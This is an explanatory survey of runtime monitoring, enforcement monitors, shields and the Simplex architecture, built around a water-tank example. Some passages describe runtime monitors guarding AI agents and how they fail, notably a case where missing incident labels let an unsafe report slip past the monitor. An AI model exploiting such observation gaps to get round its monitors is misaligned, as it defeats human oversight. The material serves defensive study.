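# Runtime monitoring, shielding and statistical guarantees: between proof and testing

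## What do a proof and a test each establish?

Runtime monitoring, safety shields, statistical model checking and conformal prediction provide assurance about systems that are too complex to prove fully correct and too varied to test exhaustively. Each combines proof with observation, and the resulting guarantee is usually weaker than a theorem about the whole system but stronger than a record of successful trials. These methods take most of their vocabulary from proof and testing, which are older.

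### Traces and properties

A system here is anything that moves from state to state, such as a program, a robot or a valve controller. Each run produces a trace, the sequence of states or events that the system passes through. A specification states precisely which traces are acceptable. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property when every sequence it can produce is in the set. "Correct" therefore means only that the specification allows every trace the system can produce.

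The computer scientist Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove into two kinds. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property a requirement that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made the division exact. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a trace σ. Then P is a safety property if

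σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

so every violation shows in a finite part of the trace, and nothing that happens later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, which means that no finite trace can violate it. That two processes never use the same resource at once is a safety property; that a program terminates is a liveness property. Many requirements mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

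A recording of a running system can reveal a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property, because the required event may still happen after the recording stops. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the valve eventually opens" is a liveness property, but "the valve opens within ten seconds of a request" is a safety property, because a recording can show that the ten seconds passed and the valve stayed shut. "Safety" is a technical term here and covers any forbidden event, whether or not it is dangerous.

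### The water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank simple enough to calculate by hand, and it serves as the example from here on. The tank holds 100 litres, and a controller opens and closes its inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whatever the valve setting. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand, so the controller is meant to learn a policy that uses little energy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

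The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about traces. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The second line requires that if a valve is open now and closed one step later, it stays closed for two more steps. The third line requires the same with open and closed swapped. All of these are safety properties.

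The figures for inflow and outflow belong to the environment model, not the formula. This model describes how the world responds to actions, and a guarantee is proved relative to it. In the tank's model, the level changes in one second by between 0 and +2 litres if the valve is open, and by between −1 and 0 litres if it is closed. The model contains no probabilities, and any sequence of flows within these ranges is possible. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment can do and may include things the real environment never does. A guarantee about a conservative model also holds for the real tank.

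### Proving a controller

A formal verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). It returns yes or no, depending on whether the modelled system satisfies the property in the modelled environment. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a trace that violates the property.

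Suppose a simple controller reads the level once a second. It opens the valve if the level is below 10 litres, closes it if the level is above 90, and otherwise leaves it alone. It keeps each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank starts at 50 litres. Proofs of safety properties rest on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Here the invariant is that the level is between 9 and 92 litres.

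The level can rise only while the valve is open. When the valve opens, the reading is below 10, and the three compulsory seconds add at most 6 litres, so the level is still below 16 when the controller may act again. The valve then stays open until a reading exceeds 90. The previous reading was 90 or less, and one second adds at most 2 litres, so the valve closes at 92 or below. The three compulsory seconds after closing remove at most 3 litres from a level above 90, leaving it above 87. The valve then stays closed until the first reading below 10, which cannot be lower than 9. This argument covers every pattern of flow within the ranges, for any length of time, without running the controller.

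Now change the rule so that the valve opens whenever the level is below 95 litres. A verifier would answer no, perhaps with this counterexample: the level is 94.5 litres, the valve opens, 2 litres a second flow in, nobody draws any water, and three seconds later the level is 100.5. (The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute for the tank keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, for just this reason.)

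The proof for the first controller also has limits. If a pipe bursts and 4 litres a second run out, the tank can be empty two seconds after the valve opens. If the level sensor sticks at 50 while the valve is open, the tank overflows. Neither event refutes the proof, because its premises are false for that tank. The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a proof shows code conforms to a specification, and that conforming code can still have bugs. The formula for the tank has no term for temperature, so the tank can satisfy it even when the water is scalding.

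Widening the environment model helps only up to a point. If the tank's model allows an outflow of any size, no controller can pass verification. Seshia and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model loose enough to include everything is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

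### Testing a controller

A test runs the controller on the real tank or on a simulator and compares the resulting traces with the specification. A tester might connect the controller to a tank in an occupied building for a week, log the level and the valve setting every second, and search the 604,800 entries for an overflow, an empty tank or a setting that changed too soon. If the search finds nothing, the specification held on that trace. An advantage of testing on the real tank over the proof is that no one has to model the sensor, valve and pipes. Testing on a simulator loses part of this advantage, because the simulator is itself an environment model and can be wrong in the same ways as the proof's model.

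The faulty controller, which opens the valve below 95 litres, could easily pass. With an ordinary inflow of 1.5 litres a second and an outflow of 0.5, the level rises from 94.5 to 97.5 litres during the three compulsory seconds. The tank overflows only if it is nearly full, inflow is strong and there is almost no demand in the same three seconds, and a week of normal use may not include that combination.

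*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) contains the best-known statement of the limits of testing: it can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of inputs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but since nobody could tell in advance which ones, all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly establish that a mechanism is correct without using its internal structure. Lamport made a similar case for concurrent programs, which have too many possible orders of execution to test exhaustively.

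Wayne lists exceptions to the remark. If the set of inputs is small, a tester can try them all. A proof can also shrink the set by showing that an entire class of inputs behaves alike, so that one test per class is enough. The tank is a small example. While the valve stays open for its three compulsory seconds, the level rises highest with an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 0. If the level stays safe in a trial at those flows, it will also stay safe with any lower inflow or higher outflow from the same starting level, so the trial replaces part of a calculation.

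Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes the results of applying both methods to one real program. Ten AI agents had used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to write a file-compression library called lean-zip and prove that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte always returns the original. Gopinathan then had an AI agent fuzz the library, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory fault in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and that the proof assumed was correct. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the library's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything.

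Both faults lay outside what the proof covered, which counts in the proof's favor. But users run the whole program, and it took a test to find the false assumption about the runtime. A proof also depends on the assumption that its checker is correct. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a set of release notes in The Lean Language Reference, describes the fix for a bug that could make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Dijkstra had already addressed the objection that real machines lack the perfect arithmetic of his proofs. He replied that a programmer should state which properties of the machine a proof relies on, and that the machine must then have them.

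### Risk limit and confidence level

A risk limit is the highest probability of a bad outcome that those responsible will tolerate. It needs a unit, such as "per day", because the probability of at least one bad outcome grows over time. If the limit for a tank overflowing is 1 in 1,000 per day and the days are independent, a tank exactly at that limit has about a 31 per cent chance of overflowing at least once in a year.

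A confidence level is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct statement over repeated samples. Suppose an engineer tests the tank on many simulated days and reports, with 95 per cent confidence, that the daily probability of overflow is below a risk limit of 1 in 1,000. The 95 per cent means that if many engineers repeated the study with fresh samples, at least 95 in 100 would make a true statement. It does not mean that the tank avoids overflowing on 95 per cent of days.

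The confidence level and the bound on the probability of failure both matter. An engineer who has 99.9 per cent confidence that the daily probability of overflow is below 1 in 10 may still have a very bad tank. A bound of 1 in a million at 50 per cent confidence is of little use, even if the tank is good. For a fixed number of runs without failure, a stricter bound lowers the confidence, so establishing with high confidence that failures are rare takes a great many runs. The confidence level also accounts only for bad luck in the sample, so if all the simulated days have summer demand, the 95 per cent does not apply to winter.

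The proof for the first controller shows that the probability of overflow is zero within its model, and it has no confidence level because it uses no sample. If the model gave probabilities for the flows instead of ranges, a proof could give an exact probability of overflow for that model, such as 0.0004 per day. But someone would still have to find the flow probabilities, most likely by measuring flows on a limited number of days, and those estimates would need a confidence level.

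### Between proof and testing

The methods between proof and testing fall into four families. Runtime verification adds a monitor, a component that reads a running system's trace and checks it against a specification. A shield is a monitor that can also intervene. Engineers compute it from a specification and a model of the environment, and it allows only actions after which the system can still be kept safe. Statistical model checking uses random runs to estimate or test the probability that a system meets its specification. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a region around a prediction, such as the water level ten seconds from now. The region contains the true value with a chosen probability.

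Each family omits something that a full proof requires. A shield for the tank works without any analysis of the learned controller, which may be far too complicated to analyse, but Alshiekh and colleagues say its main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. A monitor that only observes can work without a model of the pipes, but it still depends on the level sensor. An estimate from random runs needs no invariant, but it is useful only if the runs resemble the tank's later operating conditions. It is therefore an open question whether combining proof with observation removes assumptions or only replaces them with others, and whether those others are easier to check.

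## What can a monitor conclude from a single run?

Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a specification, while the system is running or afterwards from a log. A tool translates the specification into a monitor, extra code in the system reports events to the monitor, and the monitor outputs a verdict after each event. Defining these verdicts takes care because a specification describes whole traces, which may be infinite, and the monitor has only the beginning of one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines a set of verdicts for linear temporal logic that later research builds on.

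### From a formula to an automaton

The tank's specification used two operators of this logic, G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step". Two more matter here. F p means that p holds at some step, now or later. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Suppose the tank gets a start-up rule: the valve must stay closed until the level sensor has passed a self-test. As a formula, this is

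```
¬open U tested
```

For a finite trace u and a formula φ, Bauer and colleagues define three verdicts:

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy φ and others do not.

There are infinitely many continuations, so the monitor cannot try them one by one. Instead, the tool analyses them in advance by building two Büchi automata, one for φ and one for ¬φ. A Büchi automaton is a finite network of states with transitions labelled by events. It accepts an infinite trace if the trace can lead it through an accepting state infinitely often. For each state, the tool checks whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace starting there. If it does, the state is live.

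Some continuation of a finite trace satisfies φ exactly when the trace can lead the automaton for φ to a live state, and the automaton for ¬φ shows in the same way whether some continuation violates φ. The monitor runs both automata on the same events. Its verdict is true once the automaton for ¬φ has no live state left, false once the automaton for φ has none, and undecided as long as both have one. The tool makes both automata deterministic, merges them into one machine and reduces that to the smallest equivalent.

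The machine for the start-up rule has three states. It starts undecided, moves to "true" if the sensor passes its test, moves to "false" if the valve opens first, and otherwise stays where it is. In the worst case, such a machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But for the real specifications that Bauer and colleagues tried, the number of states was about equal to the formula's length.

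### Getting events out of the system

Instrumentation is the code that sends events to the monitor. In the tank example, the loop that reads the level and sets the valve once a second could pass both values to the monitor. In larger software, a tool rewrites the program so that certain function calls also send the monitor a message.

In *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*, Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017) sort monitoring designs by how much the system waits for the monitor. Their example rule is that no user may make a transaction before logging in. At one extreme, the whole system stops at every event until the monitor has processed it. At the other, the system puts events in a buffer and carries on, which slows it little, but the forbidden transaction may be complete before the monitor gets to it. A compromise is to wait only at transactions, since a login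 cannot break the rule. Offline monitoring reads a log after the run, so it disturbs the system least but reports latest. A delay does not change the verdict, but can make it too late to act on.

Rules about users or files also require the monitor to keep a separate history for each user or file. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) describes PyMOP, a tool that monitors Python programs. One of its rules forbids checking a file's permissions and then opening it, because an attacker can swap the file in between. A program that checks one file and opens another does not break this rule, but a monitor that ignored file names would report a violation. PyMOP therefore splits the trace into one slice per file and runs a separate copy of the monitor on each slice.

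### Two runs of the tank

Here are the verdicts on the start-up rule for two short runs, with one event per second.

| Second | Run A | Verdict on A | Run B | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed, no test yet | undecided | closed, no test yet | undecided |
| 2 | closed, no test yet | undecided | open, no test yet | false |
| 3 | closed, test passed | true | open, test passed | false |
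| 4 | open | true | open | false |

The test in the third second comes too late to change run B's verdict of false, because verdicts of true and false are permanent. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove this. When a trace is extended, every continuation of the longer trace is also a continuation of the shorter one, so whatever holds for all continuations of the shorter trace also holds for all continuations of the longer one.

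A monitor can never give the verdict "true" for the requirement that the tank never overflows, G(level < 100), because the tank could always overflow later. With readings of 94.5, 96.5, 98.5 and 100.5 litres, the monitor outputs "undecided" three times and then "false". If the valve had closed in time, the verdict would have stayed "undecided", even after ten years without an overflow. Bauer and colleagues argue that a logic with only two truth values is misleading here because it cannot distinguish a requirement that the run has settled for good from one that the run has merely not violated yet.

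### Requirements that never get a verdict

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the requirement that the valve opens infinitely often, written GF opens, however long it watches. After any finite trace, the valve could open once a minute forever, which satisfies the formula, or never open again, which violates it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is undecidable from a finite trace for the same reason.

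Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace good if its verdict is true, bad if its verdict is false, and ugly if no further events can make it good or bad. For GF opens, even the empty trace is ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that an undecided trace need not be ugly. For example, the verdict on the start-up rule is undecided while the tank waits for its self-test, but the next event may settle it.

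Such requirements are common. Bauer and colleagues ran their tool on 97 formulas from a published collection of real specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always output "undecided". Getting a usable monitor in such cases usually means changing the requirement, for instance by adding a deadline.

### Asking less of the monitor

A requirement is monitorable if a monitor can check it adequately, but researchers disagree about what counts as adequate. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) compares the published definitions and arranges them in a hierarchy. At every level the monitor must be sound, meaning it never gives a wrong verdict, but the levels differ in how often it must reach a verdict. The table applies the levels to the tank, from weakest to strictest, and each example fails the condition in the row below it.

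| Level | What the monitor must do besides being sound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | nothing more | the valve opens infinitely often |
| Informative | reach a verdict on at least one trace | the self-test comes before the first opening, or the valve opens infinitely often |
| Persistently informative | always have some way left to reach a verdict | the tank never overflows, and the valve eventually opens |
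| Partially complete | detect every violation, or detect every satisfaction | the tank never overflows |
| Complete | detect every violation and every satisfaction | only requirements that all traces meet or none does |

A monitor that never outputs a verdict is sound for any requirement, so at the weakest level every requirement is monitorable and the label is useless. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly traces, which corresponds to the persistently informative level. This definition is broader than the common view that only safety properties are monitorable, but it guarantees less. For example, a monitor for "the tank never overflows, and the valve eventually opens" detects every overflow but can never report that the valve stays shut forever.

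Almost no requirements meet the strictest level. Aceto and colleagues allow a run to end at any time, so the empty trace counts as a run. A complete monitor must give a verdict on that run before the first event, and because verdicts are permanent, the same verdict applies to every other run. If runs never end, complete monitors exist for some useful requirements, such as a rule that covers only the first three seconds.

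Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, show how to use requirements that are monitorable on some traces but not on others. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", for ugly traces. Their tool searches the finished machine and assigns this verdict to every undecided state from which no path leads to "true" or "false". In one example, a rover inspects tanks of radioactive material. If it measures high radiation, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone, and if it measures medium radiation, it must keep inspecting tanks forever. After a high reading, the monitor can still confirm the move. After a medium reading, it gives up, which frees memory and computing time on the rover.

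### Compared with a proof and with a test

A proof must cover every trace and needs a model to do so, but a monitor only has to decide whether the specification allows a single trace. Bauer and colleagues note that this is usually a far easier problem and requires no access to the system's internals. The monitor's verdict is still correct if a pipe bursts and the tank runs dry, even though the proof's premises are then false.

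Without a model, "every continuation" includes continuations that no real tank could produce. Suppose the level is 20 litres and a rule requires it to reach 50 litres within ten seconds. At 2 litres a second, the tank can reach at most 40 litres in that time, so the run is bound to fail, but a monitor without a model outputs "undecided" until the ten seconds are over. Ferrando and Cardoso describe predictive runtime verification, which adds a model so that the monitor can give such verdicts early, although these verdicts can be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

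Monitoring has more in common with testing than with proof, since monitoring and testing both check only actual runs and so can miss faults that those runs don't expose. Monitoring and testing also work well together, with tests supplying the runs and the monitor checking them.

If a requirement concerns what a system could do, one run may not be enough even to find a violation. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, give the example of a server that must not be able both to receive a query and to close the connection from its starting state. Showing both abilities takes two runs, one that begins with a query and one that begins with closing the connection. If the choice between the two comes later, say after a first query, two runs prove a violation only if that first query always leaves the server in the same state.

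A monitor can also connect a proof to the real system. *From Specs to Apps* (Said and colleagues, 2026) models the encryption protocol in the messaging applications Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web. It proves secrecy and authentication properties of the models and uses a monitor to check that real runs follow closely related versions of them. The monitor uses only the application's cryptographic operations and network messages, so it can check WhatsApp even though the code is not public. Within the limits of the models, the proved properties apply to each run that the monitor accepts, but not to parts of the program that those runs never reached. The monitor also cannot detect a leak that does not appear in the reported events.

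### What the verdict takes for granted

A verdict describes only the events that reached the monitor. It is true of the system only if those events are accurate and no relevant ones are missing. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 50, the overflow monitor will output "undecided" even when the tank is overflowing.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for when observations are good enough. Write obs(τ) for what the monitor receives from a history τ, and b(τ) for the answer that τ deserves. A monitor that always gives the right answer exists if and only if, for all histories τ and τ′ that can occur,

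obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two histories look the same to a monitor but have different correct answers, the monitor must get at least one of them wrong. If no such pair exists, the monitor can look up the correct answer from what it received.

Ferrando tested this on a scripted workflow for an AI agent that sends out incident reports. Each report needs prior approval for its own incident. The script made six unsafe requests and two safe ones. With full information, the monitors stopped all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the labels that tied events to incidents, an approval for one incident passed as approval for another, and one unsafe report went out. When the monitors received no approval events, they stopped both safe reports. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) handles missing information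 differently and adds more verdicts, such as one for a requirement whose status is unknown but which will never appear violated to this monitor.

The monitor must also be correct. Bauer and colleagues proved that their construction gives the right verdicts, but the proof does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adventures in Monitorability* that errors in a monitor's code can invalidate its analysis or even disrupt the system it monitors. Ferrando compared an existing monitoring tool with an independent program on all 1,554 event sequences of up to four events, and their 5,910 verdicts agreed. This comparison is also only a test, and it did not cover longer sequences.

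### Bugs, false alarms and running time

Shen and colleagues ran the monitoring tool PyMOP on the unit tests of 1,463 open-source projects. They wrote its 73 specifications mostly from the documentation of Python and its libraries. They inspected 240 of the reported violations by hand and found that 121 were real bugs, 103 were false alarms and 16 were too hard to classify. They reported 93 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12 by the time of writing.

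The false alarms came mainly from the assumptions. Some specifications were too strict, and others forbade things that were harmless in context, such as using random numbers without a fixed seed in a program that doesn't need repeatable results. In other cases the monitor had missed relevant events. Instrumentation also affected how many violations PyMOP reported. It reported 742 when it replaced only Python-level functions and 5,813 when it also replaced functions written in C. The study does not give a rate of missed bugs, which would require knowing all the bugs in the projects.

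With PyMOP's fastest algorithm, the median project's tests took 5.78 times as long as without monitoring. The average was 12.33 times, and the worst case was 849 times. In absolute terms, the median was only about six seconds, because half of the projects had test suites that normally finish in around a second.

Monitoring overhead matters less when events are rare. Ferrando found that attaching one monitor to an agent's tool calls added 0.28 milliseconds per action, and attaching eight added 0.87 milliseconds. Those monitors returned an answer immediately without checking anything, so a real one would add its own computing time. But an agent that waits seconds for a language model between actions could run a good deal of checking without slowing down much.

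## What can a monitor prevent?

The monitor for the tank's start-up rule outputs "false" when the valve opens before the self-test, but by then the valve is already open. To prevent a violation, a monitor must receive each action before it takes effect and be able to influence what happens next. Enforcement means blocking, replacing or delaying actions so that the executed trace meets the specification.

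An enforcing monitor should be sound and transparent. It is sound if every trace it lets through is acceptable, and transparent if it changes nothing when the program's own trace is acceptable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve for a safety property, since a monitor that blocks every action never lets a forbidden one through.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

The simplest intervention is to stop the program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems belong to this class. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on three limits:

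- The monitor judges one run at a time, so the policy must be a condition that each run meets or fails on its own.
- The monitor cannot foresee the rest of the run. If a finite trace is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor must stop the program there, because the program might end before a later event puts things right. Every continuation of an unacceptable trace must therefore count as unacceptable too.
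- The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable run must have an unacceptable finite beginning.

A policy that fits these limits is a safety property, but some common security requirements do not fit them. A ban on leaking secrets is not a condition on single runs, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. The requirement that no user waits forever for a resource does apply to single runs, but no finite trace can violate it.

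A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not help, because time passes anyway. The same is true of the rule that the tank's valve must open within ten seconds of a request. A monitor can detect a violation once the deadline passes, but stopping the controller after nine seconds leaves the valve shut. If the limit counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

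Even when a policy is enforceable, the monitor must detect every relevant action and be protected from the program. One of Schneider's policies forbids sending messages after reading a file, and a two-state automaton can enforce it. But a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and enforcement fails if the monitor's definition of "send" omits one. It also fails if the program can overwrite the monitor's memory. Several such monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so engineers can split a complicated policy into simple ones.

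### Delaying a payment

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a program. An edit automaton is an abstract machine that reads the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take place. It can terminate the program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of its own. It can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later. Delaying actions lets it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

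One such requirement is the liveness property that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this requirement to compare edit automata with gates. A gate is a monitor that must decide on each action immediately, before the action takes effect. The payments are irreversible. The table shows which actions take place in two runs.

| The program attempts | Edit automaton | Gate that allows the payment | Gate that blocks the payment |
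|---|---|---|---|
| pay, then confirm | pay and confirm, both when the confirmation comes | pay, then confirm | confirm only, so the gate has altered an acceptable run |
| pay, and never confirm | nothing | pay, which violates the requirement | nothing |

The edit automaton holds the payment in a buffer and releases it when the program issues a confirmation. If no confirmation comes, no payment is made, and a trace without payments meets the requirement. A gate has no correct choice. If it allows the payment, the program may never confirm, and the payment cannot be undone. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a program that was going to confirm. Deciding at random fails too, and Ray shows that substituting another action does not help, because a different action also changes a run that was acceptable and an equivalent payment is just as irreversible.

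Edit automata enforce a larger class of properties, which Ray describes as the renewal properties. Roughly, a renewal property is one where an acceptable endless run keeps returning to points at which everything so far is in order, such as moments when no payment awaits confirmation. All safety properties belong to this class.

Buffering works only if the program can go on to confirm while its payment is still waiting. If the confirmation is a receipt that the payee sends after getting the money, the payment will stay in the buffer forever. In that case it is more practical to change the requirement to "no payment without an earlier approval", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

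### What a gate can enforce

Ray's main theorem about gates says exactly which policies they can enforce. Call a finite trace a good prefix if some acceptable trace begins with it. For any policy that at least one trace satisfies, a sound and transparent gate exists if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes.

If both conditions hold, the gate records the executed trace and blocks an action exactly when the trace with that action added would not be a good prefix.

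The policy must be a safety property, because otherwise there is an unacceptable trace x whose finite beginnings are all good prefixes. Suppose a program attempts the actions of x one after another. At each step, the actions attempted so far are also the beginning of some acceptable trace, so transparency requires the gate to allow the latest one. The gate therefore allows all of x, so it is not sound.

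Unlike Schneider's monitors, Ray's gates let the program continue after a block, but they still enforce only safety properties. A gate's memory and information determine which safety properties it can enforce. Ray's running example is an AI assistant that sends emails and transfers money. To cap the daily transfers to each recipient, the gate needs a running daily total for each recipient and a trusted clock. To stop the assistant from emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it needs a judgement on whether a text contains personal data. The theorem assumes that this judgement is always right, which is unrealistic for a language model. It also assumes that a blocked action has no effects, and so ignores delays and repeated attempts.

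### Enforcing policies that no analysis can decide

Enforcement has one clear advantage over proof. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs. One of the paper's policies forbids a program from writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup.

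No algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys this policy, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. To find out whether a program stops, one could prevent the program itself from writing to the boot sector, add an instruction that writes there after the program ends, and use the algorithm to check whether the combined program ever writes there. A monitor can enforce the policy without predicting whether a program will violate it, because it only has to intervene when the program is about to write to the boot sector.

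A monitor can enforce any policy that a static analysis can decide, by running the analysis as soon as the program loads.

This is a gain over proof because a guarantee about the wrapper (the monitor around the program) holds for any program inside it. Engineers can replace the program with a new version, or with a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, and the boot sector remains protected. But the gain is smaller than the word "undecidable" may suggest, because the result only rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs. Someone may still find a proof for a particular program. An analysis can also be cautious and reject some good programs. For example, to ensure that a program eventually stops, it could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps.

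The wrapper also guarantees less than a proof about the program. It can make a program that tries to write to the boot sector at startup harmless, but the program may be useless. Hamlen and colleagues add that a monitor usually slows the program down and may find a violation only after hours of work, which someone then has to undo. A static analysis finds the problem before the program runs.

Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some policies that monitoring cannot. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a directory with a file whose existence is secret. The policy requires each program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor cannot enforce this, because it would have to compare the actual run with a hypothetical one and might have to pause the program indefinitely to do so. But a tool can enforce it, without finding out which programs would have broken the policy,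 by rewriting each program so that every directory listing leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

A policy can also be easy to enforce but impossible to analyse. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. This matters because a mistake can leave a rule with no effect. Ray also describes a more limited language, with counters that only go up, where an algorithm can always decide this. That language can still express spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

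### When blocking is dangerous

Which policies a monitor can enforce also depends on how it can intervene. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can intervene only by terminating the program, and a policy that programs must never terminate. The monitor cannot enforce this policy because any intervention would violate it.

Blocking an email or a payment is usually safe because nothing happens, but a physical system keeps changing after a command is blocked. If the valve filling a tank is open and the monitor only blocks further commands, the tank will eventually overflow. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so if the monitor only rejects the autopilot's commands, the aircraft flies on without control. In such systems, the monitor needs a safe action to take instead, and it must act early enough for that action to work.

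Crenshaw (2008) recounts that in 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have verified. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. They then check whether the output is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If it is not, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

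A command from a flight controller is harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would keep the system within its stability margin, the range of states from which the simple controller can still stabilize it. The switching rule rejects any command that might take the system outside this range and allows all others, including poor ones.

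For the tank, the complex controller could be the learned one trained to save energy, and the backup could be the simple one with the earlier proof. Even the backup cannot stop the 6 litres that may flow in during the three compulsory seconds, so the switching rule must prevent the valve from opening at 94 litres or above. A limit of 98 litres would be too high. A larger system needs a systematic way to compute these limits, but the principle is the same.

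Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

With Simplex, engineers do not have to verify the complex controller, but they still have to verify three other things:

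- Faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software.
- The simple controller always runs on time.
- The simple controller works correctly despite every fault that the design allows for.

The stability margin must also be right for the real aircraft, so the guarantee still depends on a model of how the aircraft responds.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

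The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters has a similar structure, with the pilot as the component that nobody can verify. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, cites Air Force statistics on its web page *Auto GCAS* that 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or overloaded. The system predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control at the last instant, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

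Earlier systems only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why these were not enough: they produced false alarms, pilots could misread them, and an unconscious pilot could not respond. But a system that takes over the controls can also do more damage than a warning if it acts at the wrong time. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of NASA slides, lists the design criteria in order of priority:

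1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

An unnecessary pull-up is a false block, and a crash that the system fails to prevent is a miss. The criteria rank avoiding false blocks above avoiding misses. One practical reason is that pilots can switch off a system that pulls up unnecessarily, and it then can't prevent any crashes.

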